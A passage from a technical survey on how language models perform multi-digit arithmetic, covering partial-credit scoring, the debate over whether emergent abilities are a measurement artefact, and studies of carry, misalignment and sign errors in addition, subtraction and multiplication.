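A wrong digit adds one to the edit distance whatever its position. If the correct answer is 9724, the wrong answers 9725 and 2724 therefore score the same, although one is off by 1 and the other by 7,000. Relative error depends mostly on the answer's length and leading digits. By that measure, 9700, which a person could estimate without adding the last two columns, scores better than 9624, which results from adding every column correctly but forgetting one carry. Zhou and colleagues suggest that edit similarity is closer to how alike two numbers look to a person.

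Per-digit accuracy depends on how the digits are aligned. If the correct answer is 9724, an answer of 972 scores zero when aligned from the right, because each digit is one place too far to the right. Aligning from the left would give it 75%, but would give zero to 724, which has the correct last three digits.

Relative error cannot exceed 100% for a positive answer that is too small, but it has no upper limit for one that is too large, so a few huge answers can dominate an average. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using the absolute value of log(ŷ/y), which gives the same error to an answer ten times too large and one ten times too small. The formula is undefined when the model answers 0 or gets the sign wrong, so it is a poor choice for subtraction.

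Used together, these scores can show what kind of mistake a model makes, while exact match alone gives every wrong answer zero. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of Bolton and colleagues' products exactly right, but its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so they were usually close to the right size. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. On whole-number addition, the models' answers stayed roughly the right length as the numbers grew, but the digits became much less accurate. When the models had to pick the larger of two decimals, their answers to the longest problems were 30 to 60 digits too long or too short.

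Partial credit also helps when exact-match accuracy is too low to compare models. Zhou and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on multiplication, with digits grouped in ones, twos or threes. Exact-match accuracy was zero for many combinations of operand lengths, but edit similarity still showed that models using single digits needed less training data to reach a given level.

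### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose an answer has L digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Every digit must be right for the answer to be right, so the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L.

| Per-digit accuracy p | 2 digits | 5 digits | 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
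| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

If five models of increasing size had per-digit accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, their exact-match scores on ten-digit answers would be 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. The first three models would seem unable to add, and the ability would then seem to appear suddenly. To get half of its answers exactly right, a model needs a per-digit accuracy of 71% for two-digit answers, 87% for five-digit answers and 93% for ten-digit answers.

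A small test set makes arithmetic ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would probably score zero on 100 problems, the same as a model that had learned nothing. Even on a test of 2,000 five-digit addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's score of 0.05% came from a single correct answer.

Real errors are not independent, so the formula can predict a score that is too low or too high. If a model gets every digit right on half the problems and every digit wrong on the rest, p is 0.5 but exact match is 50% at any length. If a model always gets seven digits of an eight-digit answer right and guesses the eighth, its average per-digit accuracy is about 89%, for which the formula predicts 38% exact match, but its true score is 10%. GPT-3.5 behaved somewhat like this on the comma-free sums where Singh and Strouse found most of its errors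 in the fourth digit.

Per-digit accuracy, p, also changes as the operands get longer. GPT-3's 80.4% on three-digit addition corresponds to a per-digit accuracy of about 93% to 95%. At that rate it would have got about 70% of five-digit sums right, but it got 9.3%. The drop came both from having more digits to get right and from much lower accuracy on each digit.

### The claim and the rescoring

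Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and stressed that such an ability could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. Few-shot arithmetic was one of their main examples. They reported that in the GPT-3 family, three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task, Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until they reached 68 billion parameters. GPT-3's steep rise on three-digit addition is now a common example of emergence, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses it to explain what the term has come to mean.

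Wei and colleagues recognized the p^L problem, writing that exact match might make gradual improvement look like emergence, and they checked for it in two ways. For six BIG-bench tasks, including the arithmetic one, they measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss fell even among LaMDA models too small to get any answers right, then fell faster at about the size where exact match began to rise sharply. They also tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps stayed at the same model sizes. Their classification of BIG-bench tasks showed less emergence in arithmetic than their headline example did, listing several simple arithmetic tasks as improving smoothly and relatively few arithmetic tasks as emergent.

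Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps were caused mainly by the choice of score, and secondarily by small test sets. They start from the observation that per-token loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model with N parameters has a per-token loss of ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, it gets each token right with probability e^(−ℓ). Its exact-match accuracy on an L-token answer is about e^(−Lℓ), and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − e^(−ℓ)).

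Charts of emergence usually show model size on a logarithmic axis, where a longer answer shifts this accuracy curve towards larger models without changing its shape. That fits the order in Wei and colleagues' list, in which three-digit sums emerge at smaller model sizes than longer ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

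For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and rose sharply for the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that token edit distance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more problems to measure very low accuracies. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

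Schaeffer and colleagues also looked beyond arithmetic. In an existing list of BIG-bench abilities claimed to be emergent, more than 92% were marked by exact string match or multiple choice. That figure would be more informative alongside the proportion of all BIG-bench tasks marked in those ways. In a more direct test, they made an image classifier's smooth progress look like a jump by counting a success only when it got several images in a row right, which is the p^L effect with images in place of digits.

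Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported cases of language models suddenly gaining abilities appear to come from the researchers' analysis. They did not claim that models never gain abilities suddenly.

### Objections to the rescoring

Berti and colleagues object that some of the rescored curves are irregular: those for products with one, three and four digits and for sums with four and five. Even smooth curves would show little about what happens between model sizes, because there are only four sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two.

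Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracies from the larger test sets on a logarithmic axis, which gives a rise from 1% to 10% as much space as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues argue that this hides a jump, because accuracy on longer answers still goes from under 10% to nearly 100%. They are right that the gain remains large, but the logarithmic chart does show that the small models had a little ability rather than none.

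Edit distance may also not measure skill at arithmetic. Berti and colleagues point out that 2724, as an answer to the sum in the first table, is one edit away from correct but 7,000 too small. This is a bigger problem for the claim that the models were gradually learning to add than for the claim that their output changed gradually. A small model could lower its edit distance by learning to reply with a number of the right length, or to get the first digit right, before it could handle a single carry. The GPT-3 experiment does not show whether the models improved in this way or by learning to add.

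Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that a nearly right sum is still wrong. A user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little help in testing whether the model can add. Exact match measures what users care about, so a jump in exact-match accuracy matters even if another score rises smoothly.

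Wei accepted that a smooth score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact match in larger models, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The formula from Schaeffer and colleagues does give a prediction for three-digit addition, because it implies that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a fixed power of model size. GPT-3's accuracy was about 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8.4% at 13 billion, so the negative logarithm fell from 4.6 to 2.5. Continuing the trend to 175 billion parameters gives about 0.22, or 80% accuracy, and the full GPT-3 scored 80.4%.

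The match is partly luck. If the smaller model's true accuracy were 0.5%, the same calculation would predict 88%. The trend also doesn't carry over to other lengths, since between 13 and 175 billion parameters the quantity fell about elevenfold on three-digit sums but only fourfold on four-digit ones. A forecaster would also have needed at least two models that already got some sums right, and the models up to 6.7 billion parameters offered very little to extrapolate from. So Schaeffer and colleagues have a good case that GPT-3's three-digit addition did not appear suddenly, but Wei is right that the smaller models' results were of little use for predicting it.

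Arithmetic is an easy case for such forecasts because the steps are known. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares exact match to clearing a one-metre hurdle, where an athlete's jumps get higher gradually but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts that many sudden gains in ability are of this kind, but rejects the conclusion that all emergence is a mirage. For many real tasks, especially ones that need a long chain of reasoning, nobody knows in advance which smaller skills must be combined, so there is no known per-step accuracy to raise to the power of L.

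### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Later studies mostly test whether sudden changes still appear under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measures progress by a model's loss on its training text instead of its size. According to Berti and colleagues, the study trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On two multiple-choice exams, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then rose, even under scores based on the probability of the correct option. This is good evidence that the choice of score doesn't explain every jump, but it has little bearing on sums because neither exam tests multi-digit arithmetic.

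*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested addition by training small models from scratch and checking whether they could add numbers longer than those in training. Berti and colleagues report that it trained 200 to 250 models at each model size, differing only in their random starting point. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on longer numbers and one that mostly failed. A chart that follows one random start across sizes can therefore show a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the start chosen. The chance of being in the successful group rose smoothly with size. If the same holds for large models, the GPT-3 family, which has only one training run at each size, cannot show whether the ability to add appears suddenly.

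A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to split a model's total loss into contributions from groups of similar examples, and tried it on generated arithmetic problems. Some groups improved abruptly while the total fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues begin their argument by inferring from a smooth overall loss that each skill is learned smoothly, and this result weakens that inference.

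Sharp jumps are harder to find when many finished models are compared. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of open models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks that included school and competition mathematics. Scores on every benchmark rose and fell gradually with size, with no sharp transition. These models differ in training data and methods as well as size, so pooling them could blur a jump that would be clear within one family.

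*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that would address both Schaeffer's claim and Wei's demand for a prediction. Researchers would score models of many sizes by exact match and by a continuous measure, such as edit distance or the probability of the correct answer. They would use the smaller models' continuous scores to predict the size at which exact match should rise, then compare that prediction with the size at which it actually rises. A jump in the continuous measure would count as evidence of a real discontinuity.

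## How addition and subtraction fail as numbers get longer

Larger models add more accurately, but each model still loses accuracy as the numbers get longer. The fullest account of how this happens comes from Bie and colleagues at Google, who tested each model on 10,000 sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake.

### Falling and uneven accuracy

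Accuracy fell with length in all six models that worked without running code: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Newer models have since replaced them. Bigger models tended to do better, but Bie and colleagues doubt that size alone will solve the problem, because long addition needs only a few simple operations and the biggest models still get them wrong.

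Accuracy fell unevenly, and models sometimes scored higher on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Chance explains some of this, but GPT-5 was consistently more accurate when the digit count was a multiple of three. At those lengths, a number divides evenly into GPT-5's three-digit tokens. The gap was clearly larger than the sampling error, especially for long numbers.

### Adding numbers that are out of line

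To add two long numbers, a model has to pair the digits that have the same place value. For example, the sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. If the model places the second number one column too far to the right, it in effect adds 5555550 and 123456 and gets 5679006. Bie and colleagues call this a misalignment error.

An answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match the sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places in either direction. Six digits are enough because a random answer would match one of these shifted sums only about 0.002% of the time. Requiring more digits to match would miss many cases, since a model that starts out misaligned usually makes further mistakes.

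| Model | Errors that are misalignments or close-carry mistakes, % | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | One digit |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 | Three digits |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | Three digits |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | Varies, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | One digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | One digit |

Misalignments made up most of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and close-carry mistakes made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's. These are shares of each model's own errors, so they can't be used to compare the models' accuracy.

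In every model that has a usual shift, that shift is one full token. In every model except GPT-5, the shift nearly always put the second number too far to the right, as in the example. Bie and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually write the longer number first when they add numbers of different lengths. The second number would then often start further to the right in the sums used to train a model.

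The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all group digits in threes, rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. The other models, which split numbers into single digits, showed no such cycle.

### Mistakes at close carries

The other common mistake happens at close carries, the columns that total 9 or 10 once any carry from the right is counted.

In 11 + 19 = 30, the units column totals 10. A model that misses the carry writes a 2 in the tens place. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units column totals 9, and a model that carries when it shouldn't writes a 3 in the tens place. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 has no close carries, because its columns total 18, 19 and 3, none of which is near 10.

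Bie and colleagues classify an answer by its leftmost wrong digit. They count a close-carry error if that digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if it is one too low and that column totals 10. If the leftmost wrong digit were random, it would meet this test about one time in 50.

Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers fitted only the close-carry pattern, 8,081 fitted only the misalignment pattern, and 543 fitted both. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two clusters, one a few edits away from the correct sum and the other much further away. The near misses were largely close-carry errors, which can leave the other digits intact, and the more distant answers were largely misalignments. Partial-credit scoring would therefore give a much higher score to a model that makes carry errors than to one that misaligns its operands, even if both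 get the same number of sums right.

The remaining errors, which include the runaway answers (those at least 50% too long) and others that fit no pattern, make up 37% of GPT-5's errors but less than 8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### A fixed chance of error at each close carry

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carry mistakes, in which a language model errs independently at each close carry with the same probability p and gets all other columns right. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n.

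About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If a language model gets each one wrong with probability p = 2%, its chance of a correct answer is 0.98^15, or about 74%. The same model would get about 90% of 25-digit sums right, because they have about five close carries.

The researchers tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, leaving out any that a model got wrong in some other way. Because they set each model's p to match its error rate on those sums, the formula was bound to give the right overall accuracy. They therefore checked whether it also predicted where the first mistake fell. If p is constant, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)^i.

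The results were often close to this prediction, and Gemma 3 27B fitted it best. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which is consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. The formula also leaves out misalignment, so it cannot predict the total score of a model such as GPT-5.

The assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every digit may also fail when the length changes. If it held, doubling the length would square the accuracy, so a model that got 88% right at 50 digits would get about 77% right at 100. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on sums of increasing length, with no tools, and found that accuracy fell faster than that for every model.

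The study describes the fall in accuracy with the formula exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)), where N is the number of digits, β₀ is the starting error rate per digit, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra digit. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, the formula gives an accuracy of 88% at 50 digits and 49% at 100. Several other formulas fitted the data about as well, so the evidence supports an accelerating fall but doesn't single out this curve.

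These results are consistent with those of Bie and colleagues. The chance of a slip could be constant throughout a 75-digit sum and still be higher in a 150-digit one, and the faster fall in accuracy includes errors of every kind. The test design may also have contributed to the fall, since each prompt contained ten problems and longer numbers made the whole reply longer. Carries can't fully explain the fall, because accuracy fell in the same way when the models only had to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet.

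### Writing the leading digit first

A model that answers directly has to work out any carry into the leading digit before writing that digit. Baeumel and colleagues argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models do this by looking only one column ahead.

In 147 + 293, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13. The tens column carries regardless of the units digits, so the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens column carries only if the units column does. The units digits add up to 12, so both columns carry and the answer is 402. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens digits cannot determine whether this answer starts with 3 or 4.

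Baeumel and colleagues tested this on two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, both since replaced. They used five sets of 100 sums of three-digit numbers. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B, % | Gemma-7B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens, whatever the units | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 |
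| Tens digits total 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 |
| Tens digits total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 |

Almost all the first-digit errors were in sums whose tens digits total 9, as the theory predicts. But a model that used nothing beyond the tens column would get the first digit of those sums right only about half the time. Both models did much better, so they must have had some information about the units. Baeumel and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the models' internal activations. While a model was writing the first digit, the classifiers recovered the last digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

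The paper's estimate of overall accuracy has a similar weakness, because it treats the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. A one-column lookahead settles the carry for every total except 9, where a guess is right half the time. This gives (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%, which is close to what the two models scored on first digits. But two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, so the estimate should be 95%, and three of the four measured scores are higher than that.

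Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token and got nearly every sum in the five sets right. It had difficulty when the answer took two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token is 223, and its last digit depends on a carry from the hundreds column. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so there is a carry only if the tens column also produces one. In sums like this, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply.

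Adding more numbers makes the lookahead less reliable, because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, a carry can be as high as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column totals leave the carry uncertain. Without solved examples, Llama-3-8B got 99.2% of two-number sums right but 59.5% of four-number sums. Mistral-7B fell from 93.4% to 41.7%, and Gemma-7B from 96.5% to 37.6%. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

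However, sums with long runs of carries are not always the hardest. The three checkpoints tested in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* got 96.8% to 100% of the sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits merely looked as if they would set off such a run. According to the paper, some of its constructed long-carry problems are easier than more varied ones. A sum such as 9999 + 1 has an obvious pattern, so a model that does well on it may not do well on carries in general.

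Runs of columns whose digits each total 9 can also cause failures that a random test rarely finds. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model lost accuracy as the numbers grew, while all ten modified versions got every sum of 1 to 30 digits right in a test of 3,000 problems. But the agent reported that a run of 5 to 8 columns that each total 9, depending on the version, could make the model fail. A random test of that size has only about a one in four chance of containing a run of five such columns.

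### Carry potential

The carry into a column can depend on every column to its right. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines their effects into a single number, the carry potential. It is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The whole-number part of the carry potential is the correct carry.

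The paper's example is 123 + 392 + 136. The carry into the hundreds column comes from the tens digits, which total 2 + 9 + 3 = 14, and the units digits, which total 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. Dividing these totals by 10 and 100 gives a carry potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the carry makes 6, and the answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that a model computes something like this number internally, with some random error, and then rounds it down. They call this the noisy quantization model. A small error leaves a value of 1.51 between 1 and 2, so the carry is still 1, but a small downward error can push 1.02 below 1 and turn the carry into 0. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry depends only on σ and on how far the value is from the whole numbers on either side. The table uses σ = 0.05, the researchers'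 estimate for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Carry potential | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | Almost zero |
| 1.10 | 1 | 2% |
| 1.05 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.98 | 0 | 34% |

Close carries are a special case of this. When two numbers are added, a column that totals 9 has a carry potential from 0.9 to just under 1, and a column that totals 10 has one from 1 to just under 1.1. So the close carries in the Google study are exactly the cases where the carry potential is within about 0.1 of the threshold.

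The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and asked it to write only the answer. Errors were most common where the carry potential was near a whole number and rarest near the halfway points, such as 1.5. The formula fitted this pattern fairly well, with an R² of 0.80. In a sample of 705 wrong digits, 93% were off by exactly one, as a wrong carry would produce. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B with 12-digit numbers and in Gemma-3-4B-IT with ten-digit numbers, though the fit was a little looser.

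Adding more numbers made the estimate noisier. The fitted σ rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At σ = 0.25, even a carry potential of exactly 1.5 would produce a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-4B computes a carry potential by changing its internal activations, because a curve that fits the errors doesn't prove that it does. They shifted the activations along the direction that separates states with a smaller carry from states with a larger one, and the model's next digit changed accordingly. In the four cases they describe, a smaller shift changed the digit when the carry potential was near a whole number.

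The researchers then checked which part of the calculation was unreliable. Qwen3-4B originally got 86.3% of digits right. When they rebuilt each digit from the true carry and the column total they read from the model's activations, 96.0% were right. When they used the true column total and the carry they read from the activations, 90.5% were right. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to add the digits in a column fairly well and to make most of its errors in the carry.

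The noise account may also explain why Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did better than a coin flip on the difficult sums. When the tens digits total 9, the units digits still move the carry potential anywhere from 0.90 to 1.08, and values at either end are much less likely to produce an error than those in the middle. With σ = 0.05 and random units digits, the formula predicts errors on about 32% of the sums with a carry and about 24% of those without one. The measured rates were between 14% and 29%. This is only a rough check, because σ comes from a different model and from sums of three longer numbers.

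The account has so far been tested mostly on addition, and only on models that write one digit per token. It also doesn't explain misalignment, in which a model pairs the wrong digits and gets a wrong answer no matter how accurately it estimates the carry.

### Subtraction and the missing minus sign

GPT-3 did clearly better on three-digit subtraction than on three-digit addition, and about equally well on both at four and five digits. One possible reason for the gap is that half the three-digit sums have four-digit answers, while the differences never have more than three digits. In subtraction, the model therefore never had to work out whether the answer would start with an extra digit. Brown and colleagues' scores aren't enough to tell whether this is the cause.

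Subtraction has a similar lookahead problem. A column borrows from its left neighbour when its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit. If the two digits are equal, the column borrows only if the column to its right does. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on the units, as in 554 − 352, which is 202, and 552 − 354, which is 198. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether models handle borrows with the same short lookahead.

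Jobanputra and colleagues tested eight open base models on subtraction, with the first operand larger in half the problems and smaller in the other half. Nearly all the models did well when the answer was positive, but Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B scored below 5% when it was negative.

The Gemma-2 and Qwen3 problems in the main test used only one-digit numbers, so length did not cause this failure. The models failed on questions like 3 − 7 and made the same mistake when the problem was written as −7 + 3.

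The table shows the percentage of problems with negative answers that each model got right. In the fourth column, an answer counts as correct even if its minus sign is missing. The last column is for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples | Base model, five examples, sign ignored | Instruction-trained, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
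| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

With five solved examples, the base models usually gave the right number but left off the sign. Without examples, ignoring the sign raised accuracy above 95% for the two OLMo-2 models, but only to 25% for Gemma-2-9B and 37% for Qwen3-8B, which means many of Gemma's and Qwen's answers were wrong in other ways too.

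The models may have had information about the sign even when they left it out. Jobanputra and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and these could tell whether the answer should be negative more than 99% of the time. However, a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use when it writes an answer.

Instruction training nearly removed the problem. The researchers suggest that the models learned to write negative answers from their training examples, and the datasets used to train OLMo-2 do contain subtractions with negative answers. Some of the improvement may also have come from having room for written working, because the instruction-trained models could write up to 500 tokens and the base models only up to 20.

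Longer numbers received less attention. In an appendix, Jobanputra and colleagues tested operands of up to three tokens. Addition became less accurate as operands got longer, and subtraction was still less accurate than addition. No published study seems to measure subtraction at every length, as the Google study did for addition, or to test it separately on the strongest late-2026 models.

### Long sums on late-2026 models

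Nobody appears to have repeated the Google study's length-by-length test on the newest models either. The closest available result is from *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which tested ten language models on 220 problems, with 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207.

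These three models made mistakes only on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, of which they got 37, 36 and 27 right. They did much better than the models in the Google study, most of which already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

The two tests aren't equivalent, though. Mohsenvand allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, enough to write out a long calculation first, so the scores don't show how well these models add directly. With only 20 problems per length, a perfect score is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit, and in the same form as its correct ones, so a user would have had no obvious sign of an error.

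Weaker models did worse. Five open models got between 149 and 199 problems right, and mostly failed because they ran out of tokens on the longest problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, got 23 right when it answered directly and only 3 when it wrote out its working.

Mohsenvand then trained that small model to add one column at a time, and it got all 220 right. An ordinary program shows the model one column and the incoming carry, writes down the digit the model chooses, and moves one place to the left. Addition has only 242 possible columns, counting blanks and carries, so Mohsenvand could check every one. Because the program keeps the columns aligned and the model never has to look ahead, a model that passes all 242 checks will add numbers of any length correctly.

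## How multiplication fails as numbers get longer

Adding two numbers involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 in each column. Long multiplication also works column by column, but a column can involve many pairs of digits and produce a large carry. Models therefore start to fail at much shorter lengths when multiplying than when adding.

### How the columns build up

Each digit of one operand is multiplied by each digit of the other, and the places of the two digits determine the column for their product. A tens digit times a units digit goes in the tens column, and a tens digit times a tens digit goes in the hundreds column. The table shows 347 × 682 worked out this way.

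| Column | Digit products | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 2 = 14 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 64 | 65 | 5 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 2 + 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 = 80 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Thousands | 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 3 × 6 = 18 | 23 | 3 | 2 |

Multiplying 682 by 347 gives 236,654. The tens digit depends on two products of single digits and the carry from the units. The hundreds digit depends on three more products, plus a carry of 6 that comes from the three products to the right. So the hundreds digit depends on six of the nine digit products.

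Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the general rule as follows, numbering the columns from 0 at the units:

s_k = the sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

r_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10, rounded down

Here a_i and b_j are digits of the operands, c_k is the digit of the answer in column k, and r_k is the carry out of that column.

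Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes 4 single-digit products, two three-digit numbers take 9, and two four-digit numbers take 16. Doubling the length of the operands doubles the number of columns in an addition but quadruples the number of single-digit products in a multiplication. The carries also get larger. In 9999 × 9999, the carry out of the thousands column is 35.

### Right at both ends

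The first and last digits of a product are easier to find than the middle digits, which have no shortcut. The units digit of 347 × 682 depends only on 7 × 2. The leading digit usually follows from a rough estimate, because 300 × 700 = 210,000 starts with a 2, as the exact answer does. An estimate can give the wrong leading digit when the product is near a point where that digit changes (30 × 30 is 900, but 34 × 34 is 1,156), though most problems are not that close to one.

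*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%, and that accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew. The paper also showed that a model can often guess the first and last digits of a product from the first and last digits of the operands, so getting those digits right is weak evidence that the model multiplied.

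Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, measured how confident older open models were in the digits at each end of the answer. They ran Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B and Mistral-7B many times on the same problem, switching off random parts of the network each time, and looked at how the predictions varied. The prompts contained two solved examples and did not allow written working.

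For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both Llama models correctly gave 2 as the first digit with high confidence. They gave the correct last digit, 4, in only about 20% of samples, even though it can be found from 2 × 2 alone. The table gives Mistral-7B's average confidence in the correct digit over ten problems of each size.

| Operands | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the earlier correct digits supplied |
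|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 digits | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 3 × 3 digits | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 × 4 digits | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 5 × 5 digits | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Each figure is rough because it is based on ten problems, but the pattern is clear, and Llama 2-13B showed it too. The researchers think the models probably round, for example turning 592 × 392 into 600 × 400 = 240,000, but they did not look inside the models to check. Rounding would explain the high confidence on ordinary problems, but it can't always give the right first digit. The researchers give an extreme case in which the square of 31622776601683793319 starts with 9, while the square of the next whole number starts with 1.

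The models' poor accuracy on the last digit is harder to explain. That digit doesn't depend on any other digit of the answer, yet the models were much more confident in it when given the others. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state differs after correct and incorrect digits, and that a model that has made one error tends to make more. Part of the explanation may simply be that the models get the answer's length wrong. In the 592 × 392 example, the Llama models' most common prediction for the sixth digit was the marker that ends the answer, so they usually stopped a digit short. A model that does this can miss the last digit even if it can multiply 2 × 2.

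### The middle digits in training

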